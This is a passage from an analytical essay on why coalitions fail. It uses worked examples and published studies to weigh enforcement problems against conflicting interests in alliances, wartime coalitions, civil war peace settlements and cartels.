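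They expected a large change in a member's power, in either direction, to weaken an alliance. A member that grows weaker has less help to offer and takes a greater risk by joining a war, while one that grows stronger can defend itself and may prefer its freedom. The results supported this. Alliances were also more likely to end early after a change in a member's internal politics, a change in the outside threat, or a new alliance between one member and another state.

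These findings all concern the risk of failure. They do not show what fraction of failures each factor caused, and a strong predictor can leave many cases unexplained.

### Are democracies better allies?

In both of these studies, democracies broke fewer promises. If elections and parliaments make governments keep their word, the alliance record is direct evidence that a better means of commitment prevents some failures.

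Democracies might instead be less reliable allies because they replace their leaders often. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, describe the worry that frequent turnover makes long-term promises less credible. A new government may see no reason to fight for its predecessor's allies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch raise the same possibility in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*.

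*Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) offers a third explanation. Democracies are clustered in regions such as Western Europe, where states settled their worst territorial disputes and have since been at peace. Allies there seldom have to honour a dangerous promise. Peace may also help produce democracy, because a state without a threatening neighbour needs a smaller army and less concentrated power. Once Nieman and Gibler account for how dangerous a state's surroundings are, they find democracies no more reliable than other states. Allies of any kind break their promises more often in more dangerous environments. In 1938, democratic France abandoned Czechoslovakia, also a democracy.

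Nieman and Gibler's argument can explain Leeds's result only if democracies face easier tests, not just fewer of them. Leeds's study includes only alliances that were tested by war, so facing fewer tests would not make democratic alliances look more reliable. It is plausible that their tests are easier, since a promise to fight a distant or weak enemy is easier to keep than a promise to fight a strong neighbour.

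Democracies may also be more careful about what they sign. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) argue in *Careful Commitments* that democracies limit their obligations to ones they can keep. A government that promises only to consult its partner will nearly always keep its word, even without enforcement. A high rate of fulfilment is therefore weak evidence that a state is better able to commit than others, unless its promises were as demanding as theirs.

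### Changed interests or missing enforcement?

A defence treaty works much like mutual insurance, which affects how to classify a breach. Suppose two states each have a 10 percent chance of being attacked in the next decade, and an ally's help brings the victim a benefit of 50 and the helper a loss of 20. If both would keep the treaty, each can expect to gain 0.1 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.

Now suppose an enemy attacks B. If A helps, it loses 20 at once and gets only continued protection worth 3 a decade in return. A may well stay out even though its aims have not changed, just as an insurer would rather not pay after a fire. This is a pure commitment problem, but the narrow count includes it only if we value the treaty as it stood before anyone knew whom the enemy would attack. If we valued it afterwards, hardly any failure to join a war would qualify, because the helper nearly always loses something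 by helping.

Suppose instead that A's main rival has collapsed, cutting A's risk of attack to 2 percent while B's is still 10 percent. The treaty is now worth 0.02 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 to A, so A would be better off without it. If A stays out when B needs help, the breach belongs in the broad count but not the narrow one.

The changes that predict violations suggest that many breaches are of this second kind. An example with invented rates shows how that could affect the narrow count. Suppose there are 140 tests, half of them after an important change in one of the allies. If states break 40 percent of their promises after a change and 10 percent otherwise, there are 28 breaches after a change and 7 without one. The overall violation rate is 25 percent, as in Leeds's data. If the 10 percent risk applies everywhere, 7 of the 28 would have happened anyway, so the changes account for 21 of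 the 35 breaches. The other 14, or 40 percent, remain unexplained, even though a change makes default four times as likely in this example.

An ally that breaks a treaty after growing stronger may no longer need its partner, which would be a conflict of interest. Or it may still benefit from the treaty but default because it can now get away with doing less, as in Fearon's and Powell's models of shifting power. A breach after a change in power therefore may or may not belong in the narrow count, and the statistics do not separate the two cases.

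The evidence that major powers and non-democracies break their treaties more often suggests a lack of enforcement, because the penalty for breaking a treaty would make no difference if interests alone decided the matter. But this evidence can't separate commitment problems from conflicting interests, since a larger penalty might also have made states keep their treaties after their interests changed.

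Some recorded violations do not belong even in the broad count. When El Salvador and Honduras fought in 1969, both belonged to the Rio Pact and the Organization of American States. The data record both alliances as violated, but a member that fought for one side would have had to fight against another ally, so an enforcer could not have made it keep both promises. The American treaty with Taiwan is doubtful for a different reason. The United States had promised only to "act", and an enforcer could not have held it to more than that.

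Other allies may never have intended to keep their promises. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Blaming the Arab League* argues that the League's members keep their security system fragmented so that they can appeal to Arab solidarity without accepting binding collective action. If that is right, the seven violations happened because the members did not want to fight for one another. An enforceable version of the pact would not have saved the coalition, because they would have refused to sign it.

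Failing to join a war is also different from ending an alliance. The best figures on endings come from Leeds and Savun. Of the 304 alliances they studied, 34 percent ended in violation, 25 percent when the partners replaced the treaty with a new one, 16 percent when the treaty had served its purpose, and 11 percent when an outside power conquered a member. Most of the remaining 14 percent were presumably still in force when the data end.

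Alliances that had served their purpose did not fail. If renegotiated alliances did not fail either, the only failures are violations and conquests, and violations make up 34 of every 45 failures, or 76 percent. If every renegotiation counts as a failure, violations make up 34 of every 70, or 49 percent. For alliances between two states, the broad count is therefore between about half and three quarters of failures. The narrow count must be lower, probably much lower, because early endings often followed a change in the conditions that had made the alliance worthwhile.

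Even with enforcement, some of the violated treaties would not have survived in their original form. A government that wants to leave an alliance but cannot break the treaty can still offer its partner money, bases or a weaker guarantee. Many of the 34 percent would probably have ended in a new agreement, as a quarter of these alliances did anyway.

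## Why do partners leave a coalition during a war?

An ally that joins a war as promised can still abandon its partners later by making a separate peace, a settlement with the enemy that leaves them to fight on alone. Studies of treaty fulfilment do not count these exits.

### The incentive to leave first

Suppose A and B are fighting a common enemy. If both fight on, they win, and each gains 6 after subtracting its losses from the fighting. If both give up, each gets peace terms worth 2. If only one gives up, the enemy rewards it with terms worth 4, while the partner left behind loses and gets nothing.

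Neither partner wants to leave if it is sure the other will stay. But suppose A thinks B will stay with probability p. Fighting on is then worth 6p to A, and leaving is worth 4p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.5, so A will leave first if it thinks B is more likely to leave than to stay. B reasons the same way about A, so the coalition can collapse even though both would have preferred to fight on together.

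The enemy can make this more likely by raising its offer. If the first partner to leave gets 5, each must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will stay. If the first to leave gets 7, each does better by leaving whatever the other does, and the partners face a prisoner's dilemma. The enemy needs to win over only one of them, so it will approach the one that values victory less. If B is exhausted and would gain only 3 from a joint victory, the original offer of 4 is enough to make it leave.

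A promise not to make a separate peace can help even when no one can enforce it, if it makes the partners more confident in each other. But once the enemy offers a partner more than victory would bring, only a penalty for leaving will hold the coalition together.

### The London declaration and Russia's exit

In London on 5 September 1914, Britain, France and Russia promised that none of them would make peace separately or demand peace terms without first agreeing them with the others. The declaration set no penalty for a breach.

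Russia kept the promise for three years. In 1915, as German and Austrian armies were driving the Russians out of Poland, Germany used a Danish intermediary to sound out the tsar about a separate peace, and he refused. The Provisional Government that took over in March 1917 also stayed in the war and launched an offensive that summer. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the declaration, because Russia's allies were also lending it money and had promised it Constantinople.

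The Bolsheviks seized power that November, helped by Germany, which had let Lenin cross its territory on his way home in April 1917. They did not want Constantinople, and they called on all the warring countries to make peace without annexations. When the Allies would not take part, the Bolsheviks signed an armistice with Germany in December. In February 1918 their negotiator, Leon Trotsky, tried to end the war without signing a treaty. The German army resumed its advance, and on 3 March Russia signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, giving up Poland, Ukraine and much of the Baltic coast. Romania, which could not hold out without Russia, made its own peace in May 1918.

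Russia's exit belongs in the broad count because Russia had promised in a declaration not to make a separate peace and then made one. Enforcing that promise could have kept the Bolsheviks from signing, but it would not necessarily have kept Russia fighting effectively. The Russian army was already falling apart, and the declaration set no standard for how hard anyone had to fight.

The narrow count excludes Russia's exit from the war. The Bolsheviks preferred even a harsh peace to fighting beside the Allies until victory, partly because they needed peace to stay in power. Germany lost the war eight months later, so Russia would have been among the winners if it had held on. But the Bolsheviks could not know that, and they had already renounced the main prize of victory. Both counts would have included the case if the Provisional Government had left because it feared that France was about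 to leave.

Alex Weisiger argues that states are more likely to abandon their partners during a war when the partners fight on separate fronts and when they face defeat (cited in Mello 2019, *Paths towards coalition defection*). Both conditions applied to Russia in the First World War. The remaining Allies still won, so the number of partners who leave doesn't measure how many coalitions fail.

### How often partners leave

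Most of the recent evidence comes from smaller operations with one leading state. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) covers 43 of them. It excludes the lead states and the smallest contingents, leaving 143 troop contributions. It counts a contribution as a defection if the country pulled out or changed its mission before the lead state did.

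Partners left the American-led coalition in Iraq much more often. *When Are Democratic Friends Unreliable?* (Tago 2009) examined 37 partner states, 16 of which withdrew on their own. Mello followed 29 democracies until the coalition's United Nations mandate expired at the end of 2008, and found that 18 of their 51 leaders, each from a different country, announced an early withdrawal.

| Study | Coalition | Early exits | Share |
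|---|---|---|---|
| Pilster and colleagues | 43 operations, 1946–2001 | 19 of 143 contributions | 13% |
| Tago | Iraq | 16 of 37 states | 43% |
| Mello | Iraq, democracies only | 18 of 29 states | 62% |

Mello's figure would be 35 percent if it counted leaders instead of countries. It also includes Romania, whose Supreme Defence Council overruled the prime minister and kept the troops in Iraq. Still, the Iraq coalition was unusually fragile. Even in the countries that took part, an average of 62 percent of the public opposed the war.

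### Elections, new leaders and casualties

Pilster and colleagues found that a change of leader during an operation raised the likelihood of defection by about 10 percentage points. A new leader may judge the war differently and has less to lose by ending a commitment someone else made. But only two of the defections followed a change of governing coalition in a democracy, so the result may not apply to Iraq.

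In Iraq, new leaders who inherited a deployment were hardly more likely to withdraw than leaders who had sent the troops themselves. In Mello's data, 8 of the 22 new leaders withdrew (36 percent), as did 10 of the 29 who had sent the troops (34 percent). New leaders mattered mainly when they came from the left, as in Spain and Australia, where the incoming prime ministers had campaigned on withdrawal.

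Tago also found no effect of leadership change in Iraq, but did find that national elections hastened withdrawal. Mello disputes the election result because only 2 of the 31 leaders classed as facing an election withdrew, compared with 16 of the other 20. However, Mello's study classed leaders who stayed as facing an election if one took place at any time during their deployment, but classed leaders who withdrew that way only if the announcement came within two months of an election. With elections every four years, fewer than one of the 18 withdrawal announcements would be expected to fall that close to an election by chance, and two did. These numbers are too small to confirm Tago's result, but they do not contradict it.

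Casualties mattered more clearly. Half of the 18 leaders who withdrew had lost soldiers or civilians in Iraq and had no election coming up. Some cases also show the pressures in the example of A and B. Honduras, whose troops served in a Spanish-led brigade, took the opportunity to leave when Spain did. The Philippines left after insurgents kidnapped a Filipino contractor and threatened to behead him unless the country withdrew. The insurgents used a threat instead of a reward to get a weak partner to leave.

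These exits are hard to sort into the two counts, because some governments had made only a limited promise. New Zealand's sixty army engineers went home after two six-month rotations, and the Netherlands chose not to renew its mandate. The narrow count would also leave out Spain and Australia, because their new governments did not want to be in the war. The 10 leaders who withdrew troops they themselves had sent are harder to classify. Some may have concluded that the war was not worth fighting. Others may still have wanted the coalition to succeed but preferred to leave the burden to the United States. Both counts would include this second group if they had promised to stay.

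### Partners who join for a price

Many of these governments had never fully shared American aims. Because joining a war is costly, *The Politics of Military Coalitions* (Wolford 2015) treats a partner's cooperation as something the coalition's leader must secure through negotiation. *The Politics of Diplomacy* (Henke 2017) links a country's contributions to American coalitions with the number of institutional ties it has to the United States.

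Marina Henke gives examples of the bargaining in Engelsberg Ideas' *Europe’s geopolitical awakening has begun*. In 1950 Britain wanted to send only ships to Korea, but it agreed to send troops after the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, warned that refusing could damage the wider relationship. Greece and Turkey tied a deeper role in Korea to NATO membership, which they gained in 1952. Poland received just under $1 billion between 2003 and 2007 for its part in Iraq.

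Such payments show that partners with different aims do not necessarily have a conflict of interest in the strict sense. If sending a brigade costs a country 3 and is worth 5 to the coalition's leader, a payment of 4 leaves each better off by 1. But the payment creates its own commitment problem, because a partner paid in advance can go home early, and a leader that promises a later reward can break the promise. Tony Blair hoped that sending British troops to Iraq would secure American engagement in a wider Middle East settlement, but Britain had no way to enforce that bargain.

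### The European refusals over Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, President Trump asked European governments for support. Henke reports that they answered in very similar terms that they would protect their own citizens, bases and shipping, but would not join an offensive war they had neither chosen nor been consulted about. According to *İran savaşı Avrupa’nın kapısına dayandı* (Vatanka, 2026), the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in March that this was not Europe's war, although its interests were directly at stake. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, summed up his position as "no to war".

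The disagreement continued into July, when Washington was urging Britain and France to help lead a naval coalition in the Strait of Hormuz. Ynet's *Europe resists US push for Hormuz patrol without a stable Iran ceasefire* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the Europeans were waiting for a stable ceasefire and were still wary because they had not been consulted before the war.

Neither count includes these refusals. NATO members promise to help an ally that is attacked, but the United States and Israel had started this war. Going by what the governments said, they refused because of conflicting interests.

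Henke doubts that different views of the threat fully explain the refusals, because Europeans had held such views before earlier American wars and joined anyway. Her main explanation is that European governments are no longer willing to do almost anything to keep American support. She also suggests that Trump's unwillingness to bargain and his contempt for European governments played a part. There is some evidence that the terms mattered. On 31 July iPress's *Союзники США не поспішають втручатися у війну з Іраном*, also citing Politico, reported that some countries were making specific demands in return for support. Those countries may have held back because they disagreed with Washington over terms. Others may have doubted that Washington would keep its side of a bargain, which would be a commitment problem. Governments' public reasons are not enough to identify the obstacle, because a government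 holding out for a better offer may also say that it objects on principle.

The Europeans still gave some help. Europe Sun's *Italy denies helping Trump's war on Iran*, a reprint from the Russian broadcaster RT, quotes NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, as saying that American forces flew 4,000 to 5,000 sorties from European bases, 500 of them from Italy. The Italian military replied that its role had been technical and logistical. Many governments were evidently willing to give some support, though well short of fighting.

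### How commitment problems enlarge coalitions

Commitment problems between enemies can also create coalitions. A state that fears a rising rival may fight to destroy that rival's power, as in the earlier examples of preventive war. A war with such large aims threatens neighbouring states and offers them a share of the spoils, and it tends to last long enough for them to join. Shirkey tested this argument in *Which Wars Spread?* on the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 2008 that had the necessary data on power.

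Shirkey measured how much the balance of military and economic capabilities between the two main opponents changed over the five years ending the year before the war. If opponent A's capabilities rose from 40 to 50 while opponent B's fell from 60 to 50, the measure is 1 − (40 × 50)/(50 × 60), or about 0.33. The average was 0.20. Shirkey compared an average shift with one a standard deviation larger, about 0.38.

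The larger shift raised the chance that a great power bordering the war would join from 33 to 45 percent before 1945, and from 6.8 to 11 percent after. In wars involving a great power, it also more than doubled the chance that the warring states would attack or occupy a small neutral neighbour, from 2.0 to 4.7 percent. This supports the idea that such wars spread partly because they have larger aims, and not only because they last longer.

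The measure captures commitment problems imperfectly, because Shirkey could measure only shifts in power that had already happened, not the future ones that states feared. The data also leave out most wars involving newly independent states. Even so, the finding makes it harder to forecast what better enforcement would do. If rivals could make binding promises about how they would use their future strength, some of these wars would never start, and the coalitions that fight them would never form.

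## Do outside guarantees make civil war settlements hold?

Civil war settlements are the closest historical equivalent to an experiment on enforcement. When a government and rebels agree to stop fighting and run one state together, they form a coalition. Some of these coalitions have had an outside power to enforce their terms, and others have not. If the two groups are otherwise alike, comparing them should show how many settlements fail because they lack an enforcer.

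### Why disarming is the hard part

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, traced the difference to what happens to the armies. After a war between states, each side goes home and keeps its forces, so it is little worse off than before if the other side cheats. A civil war settlement requires the rival armies to disband or merge. The rebels have to hand over their weapons and territory before they learn whether the government will really share power, and by then they cannot force it to. The government runs a similar risk if the rebels hide their weapons.

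A small danger can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose that fighting on is worth 3 to the rebels and a settlement that both sides honour is worth 5. If the rebels disarm and the government then attacks, they lose 40, because many of them will die. With a 5 percent chance of an attack, the settlement is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 40 = 2.75 to them, so they fight on. Walter likewise argued that a plan that is 95 percent safe may look acceptable on paper but still be too dangerous for the people who have to disarm.

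Walter doubted that disarming in small steps would work in civil wars, although gradual transfers can preserve some bargains when power is shifting. At some point each side becomes too weak to defend itself, and a dishonest partner only has to wait for that moment. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has much reason to begin disarming.

Proving good faith is no easier. A group could disarm first, but it might not survive, and its opponents might still suspect it of hiding weapons. The policy paper *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter, 1997) gives the example of a rebel officer in Mozambique who buried some grenades during the peace talks in case things went wrong. He probably meant to protect himself, but nobody could have inferred his intentions from the grenades alone.

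An outside guarantor can persuade rebels to sign a settlement even if it doesn't remove all the danger. If its presence halves the risk of attack to 2.5 percent, the settlement in the example is worth 3.875 to the rebels, and they sign. But the guarantor's promise has to be believable too. According to Walter, the outside power needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already on the ground.

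### Forty-one wars

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. In 17 of them the two sides held serious talks, and in eight of those they carried out a settlement that stopped the war for at least five years. Outsiders had guaranteed six of the eight: Lebanon in 1958 and 1976, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Sudan in 1972, Zimbabwe in 1979 and Nicaragua in 1989. Walter found no case in which a guaranteed settlement failed.

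| Wars with serious talks | Number | Settlement held | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| No outside guarantee | 11 | 2 | 18% |

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the six guarantees had been distributed at random among the 17 sets of talks, the chance of all six going to the eight successful ones would have been about 1 in 440.

The two settlements that held without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, fit the theory fairly well because neither country's rivals had organised armies of their own to disband. Small bands of peasants did most of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. But Walter gave this explanation after seeing the results, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have.

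Other explanations did worse. Mediators took part in only half of the successful settlements. Wars with an ethnic basis settled slightly more often than the rest, 3 of 12 against 5 of 29. Longer and deadlier wars were also more likely to end in a settlement, but among the 17 wars that reached talks, length and death toll made no difference. Long, deadly fighting seems to push enemies to negotiate, but something else determines whether they reach a deal that holds. Once talks began, a military stalemate helped them reach one, and an outside guarantee helped more.

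The record of separatist wars counts against the theory. If disarmament is the main barrier, these wars should be easier to settle, because the two sides could form two states and each keep an army. But only 1 of 7 separatist wars ended in a settlement, compared with 7 of the other 34. The one that settled was in Sudan, where the rebels accepted a federation instead of independence. Walter suggests that governments won't give up territory because looking weak would invite new challengers. That may well be true, but a government that would rather fight than accept any partition has something closer to a conflict of interest than a commitment problem.

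The policy paper gives different figures for the same comparison, 29 percent for civil wars and 60 percent for interstate wars. It extends the period to 1992 and raises the threshold for a civil war to 1,500 deaths. The higher threshold drops 14 smaller wars, most of which one side had won outright, and the longer period adds El Salvador and Mozambique, which both ended in settlements. The number of successful settlements is still eight, now out of 29 wars, which is 28 percent rather than 29. The higher rate therefore reflects a different list of wars and doesn't mean that civil wars had become easier to settle.

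The policy paper also compares civil war talks, which succeeded 47 percent of the time, with American labour negotiations, which succeed 85 percent of the time, and civil lawsuits, 95 percent of which settle out of court. Litigants can usually ask a court to enforce a settlement, but they also don't expect to be killed while carrying it out, so enforcement can explain only part of the gap.

### What counts as a guarantee

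Guarantees have a perfect record partly because Walter classified three failed settlements, in Chad, Laos and Vietnam, as having no guarantee. In August 1979 the factions in Chad signed an accord that provided for a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo. The force did not arrive on time, and the new government collapsed by the following March. In Laos and Vietnam, outside forces were already present but left after the settlement, and fighting soon resumed.

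A rebel leader deciding whether to trust an offer of protection might count these cases as guarantees that failed. Settlements would then have held in 6 of 9 cases with a guarantee and 2 of 8 without. The difference is still large, but a promise of protection no longer looks infallible. Walter's classification suits the enforcement test, which assumes that the enforcer always turns up, but the harsher classification is a better guide to how far a real promise can be trusted. Yuen notes in *Negotiating Peacekeeping Consent* that the United Nations mission to Rwanda received less than half of the troops that the UN had agreed to send.

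Sudan's 1972 settlement counts as a success under the five-year rule, but it fell apart after eleven years, as Fortna (2004) points out in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*. Its guarantor, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie, had died in the meantime. A guarantee that gets two enemies through disarmament does not necessarily bind later governments.

### Power-sharing as a substitute

Guarantors committed fewer troops where the settlement itself left each side better able to protect its interests. Walter noticed this pattern in the treaties.

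| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Protection inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | A personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor | A southern government with its own revenue, and a southern army command drawn equally from both sides |
| Nicaragua, 1989 | 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | Self-governing zones for the rebels covering a fifth of the country |
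| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | A fifth of lower-house seats and control of the air force for the white minority |
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A four-member coalition cabinet |

Escape routes can work as a guarantor does, by making betrayal less damaging. In Zimbabwe, many of the camps where rebel soldiers gathered to disarm were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the soldiers could escape an attack. White Rhodesians could also leave, because they could keep British citizenship. In the earlier example, if an escape route cuts the loss from an attack from 40 to 20, the settlement is worth 3.75 to the rebels, so they sign even though the risk is still 5 percent.

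Seats in a government do less than outside guarantees to protect a group that has given up its army. Robert Mugabe, who led part of the Zimbabwean rebel alliance, said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than the reverse. Uganda's accord of December 1985 divided the seats on a military council and set up a new national army, but it failed after Britain and Canada declined to join the force meant to monitor the ceasefire. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo, who were fighting for an independent Biafra, an amnesty, a fair share of public jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but they still feared a massacre and did not sign.

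Walter concluded that power-sharing can reduce the outside force a settlement needs but cannot replace that force. Six guaranteed settlements are a small sample for drawing a rule about strong and weak guarantees, particularly since both of the strong ones were in Lebanon. It is safer to conclude only that political promises alone seldom reassured people who were about to disarm.

### Enforcement without soldiers

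Walter believed that peacekeepers help end a war only if someone has promised to use force. Central America is the usual counter-example. The wars in Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala all ended between 1989 and the mid-1990s with UN peacekeepers present, and in Fortna's data none had resumed by the end of 1999. The thousand or so foreigners in Nicaragua could hardly have overpowered the Sandinista army.

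Peceny and Stanley (2001), in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, argue that outsiders can end civil wars without coercion by promoting liberal democracy, which changes both the combatants' institutions and how they see themselves. If they are right, some of the success credited to outside enforcement is due to former enemies having come to want similar things, so that they need less policing.

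On another reading, outsiders can enforce a settlement without military force. Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, studied UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012 and found that they seldom used military coercion and did not need it to secure peace. War was less likely to return where a mission made political, economic or legal benefits conditional on keeping the agreement, whether or not it also had authority to use force. One document they cite, from El Salvador in 1992, concerns making the legal status of the FMLN, the rebel movement, conditional on its demobilising.

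Conditional aid works like a fine for breaking the agreement. Suppose a government would gain 4 by shutting its former enemies out of power. If donors provide aid worth 5 only while it keeps the deal, it loses more than it gains by cheating. This should work best against slow violations, such as delaying an election. A government that could destroy its rivals in a week might decide that doing so was worth losing the aid. Matanock and Lichtenheld controlled for the differences they could observe between missions, but donors may attach conditions where they already expect the parties to comply.

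Soldiers probably make some difference. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) objected that earlier research had only compared cases with a UN mission to cases without one, which is of little use to anyone designing a mission. They argued that the number and type of personnel matter too. A handful of observers and a large armed force both count as "peacekeeping" in such a comparison, but they protect a disarming army to very different degrees.

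### Do peacekeepers get the easy cases?

Outside powers choose which settlements to guarantee, which weakens all this evidence. If they choose only settlements that would have held anyway, their guarantees will look effective even though they made no difference.

Walter tried to rule out the possibility that guarantors chose wars that were already likely to settle by looking only at the 17 wars with talks, where guarantees were still strongly linked to settlement. That removes the wars in which nobody wanted to negotiate, but guarantors could still have picked the most promising talks. The histories of the negotiations are better evidence. In many cases the parties settled political and economic questions first and then stuck on security, when they should have been ready to sign if guarantees made no difference. The Zimbabwean rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send troops, and Sudan's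 rebels delayed until Haile Selassie had guaranteed their safety. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a group that doesn't want peace can also demand protection that it knows nobody will provide.

Fortna looked at a much larger set of cases, 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars, and began with the simplest comparison.

| Peacekeepers | Periods of peace | War resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
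| None | 74 | 31 | 42% |
| Unarmed observers | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Traditional, lightly armed troops | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Multidimensional, with large civilian staffs | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Peace enforcement, with a mandate to use force | 13 | 6 | 46% |

War resumed in 39 percent of cases with peacekeepers and 42 percent without them, so across all cases peacekeepers seem to make almost no difference. The missions with the most force did no better than having no peacekeepers at all. These comparisons alone are not enough to conclude that enforcement does not work.

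Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hard to keep. They went to 11 percent of the wars that ended in victory, more than 60 percent of those that ended in a treaty and more than 78 percent of those that ended in an informal truce. Peace usually lasts longer after a victory because the loser can't easily fight again, so the group without peacekeepers contains most of the easy cases. Countries with large armies, such as India and Nigeria, have also kept peacekeepers out of their own civil wars, and these countries may be less likely to relapse into war. Enforcement missions went only to wars with at least three factions, which other researchers have found harder to settle permanently.

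The result changes when wars that ended in victory are excluded. Among wars since the Cold War that ended without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers (50 percent) and 8 of 23 with them (35 percent). With so few cases, a gap of that size could arise by chance about one time in three. Some of the 16 may also have had peacekeepers from other organisations. After controlling for more of the differences between cases, Fortna concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to lasting peace. The data may understate that contribution, because they probably miss many ceasefires that collapsed quickly with no peacekeepers there to draw attention to them.

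Earlier studies had mixed results. Fortna reports that Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild, who studied only negotiated settlements, found that third-party involvement made peace last substantially longer. Amitabh Dubey, who studied all civil wars, found that peacekeeping had no significant effect.

When conflicts with and without UN intervention differ greatly, statistical estimates rely on guesses about how one group would have fared in the other's position. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, suspected that earlier results reflected such guesses more than the peacekeeping itself. They used matching, which compares conflicts where the UN intervened with similar ones where it did not. In conflicts after the Cold War, UN missions helped peace last once the fighting had stopped, but missions sent into a continuing war had no effect. This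 is roughly what the enforcement test would predict, since an enforcer can only uphold a bargain that the parties have already made. Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much the parties want peace.

Yuen's work suggests that this last difference could matter. Combatants usually have to consent to a peacekeeping mission, and they bargain over what it may do, where it may go and which countries may send troops. A side that plans to resume fighting will try to keep the mission weak, but so will an honest side that distrusts its opponent and wants to be able to defend itself. Sudan, for example, repeatedly refused a UN force in Darfur and accepted only a joint mission with the African Union. Using data on 172 ceasefires since 1947, Yuen finds evidence that such restrictions go with a greater risk of renewed war.

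Weak guarantees may fail partly because the parties who accept them are less committed to peace than those who accept strong ones. In Syria in 2012, the government and the opposition agreed to a ceasefire with UN observers, then used the pause to find more arms and reorganise. Some of these combatants would have refused a strong enforcer if one had been offered.

### How many failures enforcement could prevent

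In a later article, *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, Walter (1999) divided the nine failed negotiations by whether the parties reached a settlement. In five (Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda), they reached one and then went back to war. In the other four (Vietnam, Nigeria, Jordan and Nicaragua in 1978–79), they never reached one. Walter did not count agreements that covered only a ceasefire or the withdrawal of foreign troops, because they did not address the causes of the war.

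If all five collapsed because someone broke the terms, the broad count is 5 of 9 failed negotiations, or 56 percent. Nigeria might also count under the enforcement test, since talks there stalled over security guarantees. That would make it 6 of 9, or 67 percent, though even with an enforcer the two sides might have stalled over something else.

The narrow count depends on whether both sides would still have preferred the settlement, if honestly kept, to fighting. That is doubtful in China's case. U.S. Secretary of State Dean Acheson blamed the failure on deep distrust between Nationalists and Communists, which would make it a commitment problem. But the United States had repeatedly threatened to withhold aid from Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek unless he negotiated and made concessions. If he agreed to a coalition government only to keep the aid, he may have preferred war even to one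 that both sides honored. Without China, the narrow count is at most 4 of 9, or 44 percent.

These percentages are much lower if the question is why civil wars in general end in victory instead of settlement. Broken settlements account for only five of the 33 wars that ended in victory, or 15 percent. In 24 of the 33, the parties never held serious talks. Some of them may not have tried because they saw that no agreement would hold. Others wanted to win, and an enforcer would have had nothing to offer them. Since these enemies never formed a coalition, their wars provide little evidence about why coalitions fail, but they do show how much the answer can depend on which cases are counted.

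Fortna's comparison suggests a smaller effect for actual peacekeepers. If they caused the drop in the relapse rate from 50 to 35 percent, they prevented about 30 percent of the failures that would otherwise have happened. A perfect enforcer should do better than missions that arrive late, leave early and work under restrictions set by the combatants. For enemies who get as far as a truce or serious talks, enforcement could plausibly prevent between 30 percent and two-thirds of failures. The share is probably smaller in coalitions whose members can leave safely, because they rarely have to trust each other with their lives before the agreement takes effect.

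## Why did cartels and commodity agreements break down?

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or sharing out sales. Every member benefits from the high price but could sell more by charging slightly less than the others. Most modern cartels are also illegal, so a cheated member can't sue. Cartels should therefore be among the coalitions most likely to fail for lack of enforcement. Economists have tested this by sorting cartels according to what ended them.

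### Stigler's prediction

In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartels are unstable because their members cut prices in secret. The other members eventually find out, and a price war follows. The firms may later try again, with the same result. If Stigler was right, nearly all cartel failures result from commitment problems.

Theorists later showed that patient firms can resist the temptation to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in their research survey *What Determines Cartel Success?*, explain that for equal firms, a member's share of all future cartel profits must be worth more than the one-time gain from undercutting the others. Suppose n firms share a yearly monopoly profit of Π. A firm that undercuts the rest takes almost all of Π for one year, after which the cartel collapses and competition eliminates profits. If a firm values next year's profit at δ times the same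 profit today, keeping to the agreement is worth (Π/n) × 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds Π when δ is more than 1 − 1/n.

With four firms, δ must be above 0.75, which means the members must discount the future by less than 33 percent a year. With ten firms, the limit is 11 percent. A healthy business could easily meet the first limit but might only just meet the second.

Cartels are harder to sustain when members can cheat in secret. If a cheat in the four-firm cartel can go two years without being caught, the highest discount rate at which firms would still keep to the agreement falls from 33 percent a year to about 15. If the others notice within three months, the limit is 33 percent a quarter, which almost any solvent firm could meet. Cartels therefore have good reason to spend money on monitoring their members.

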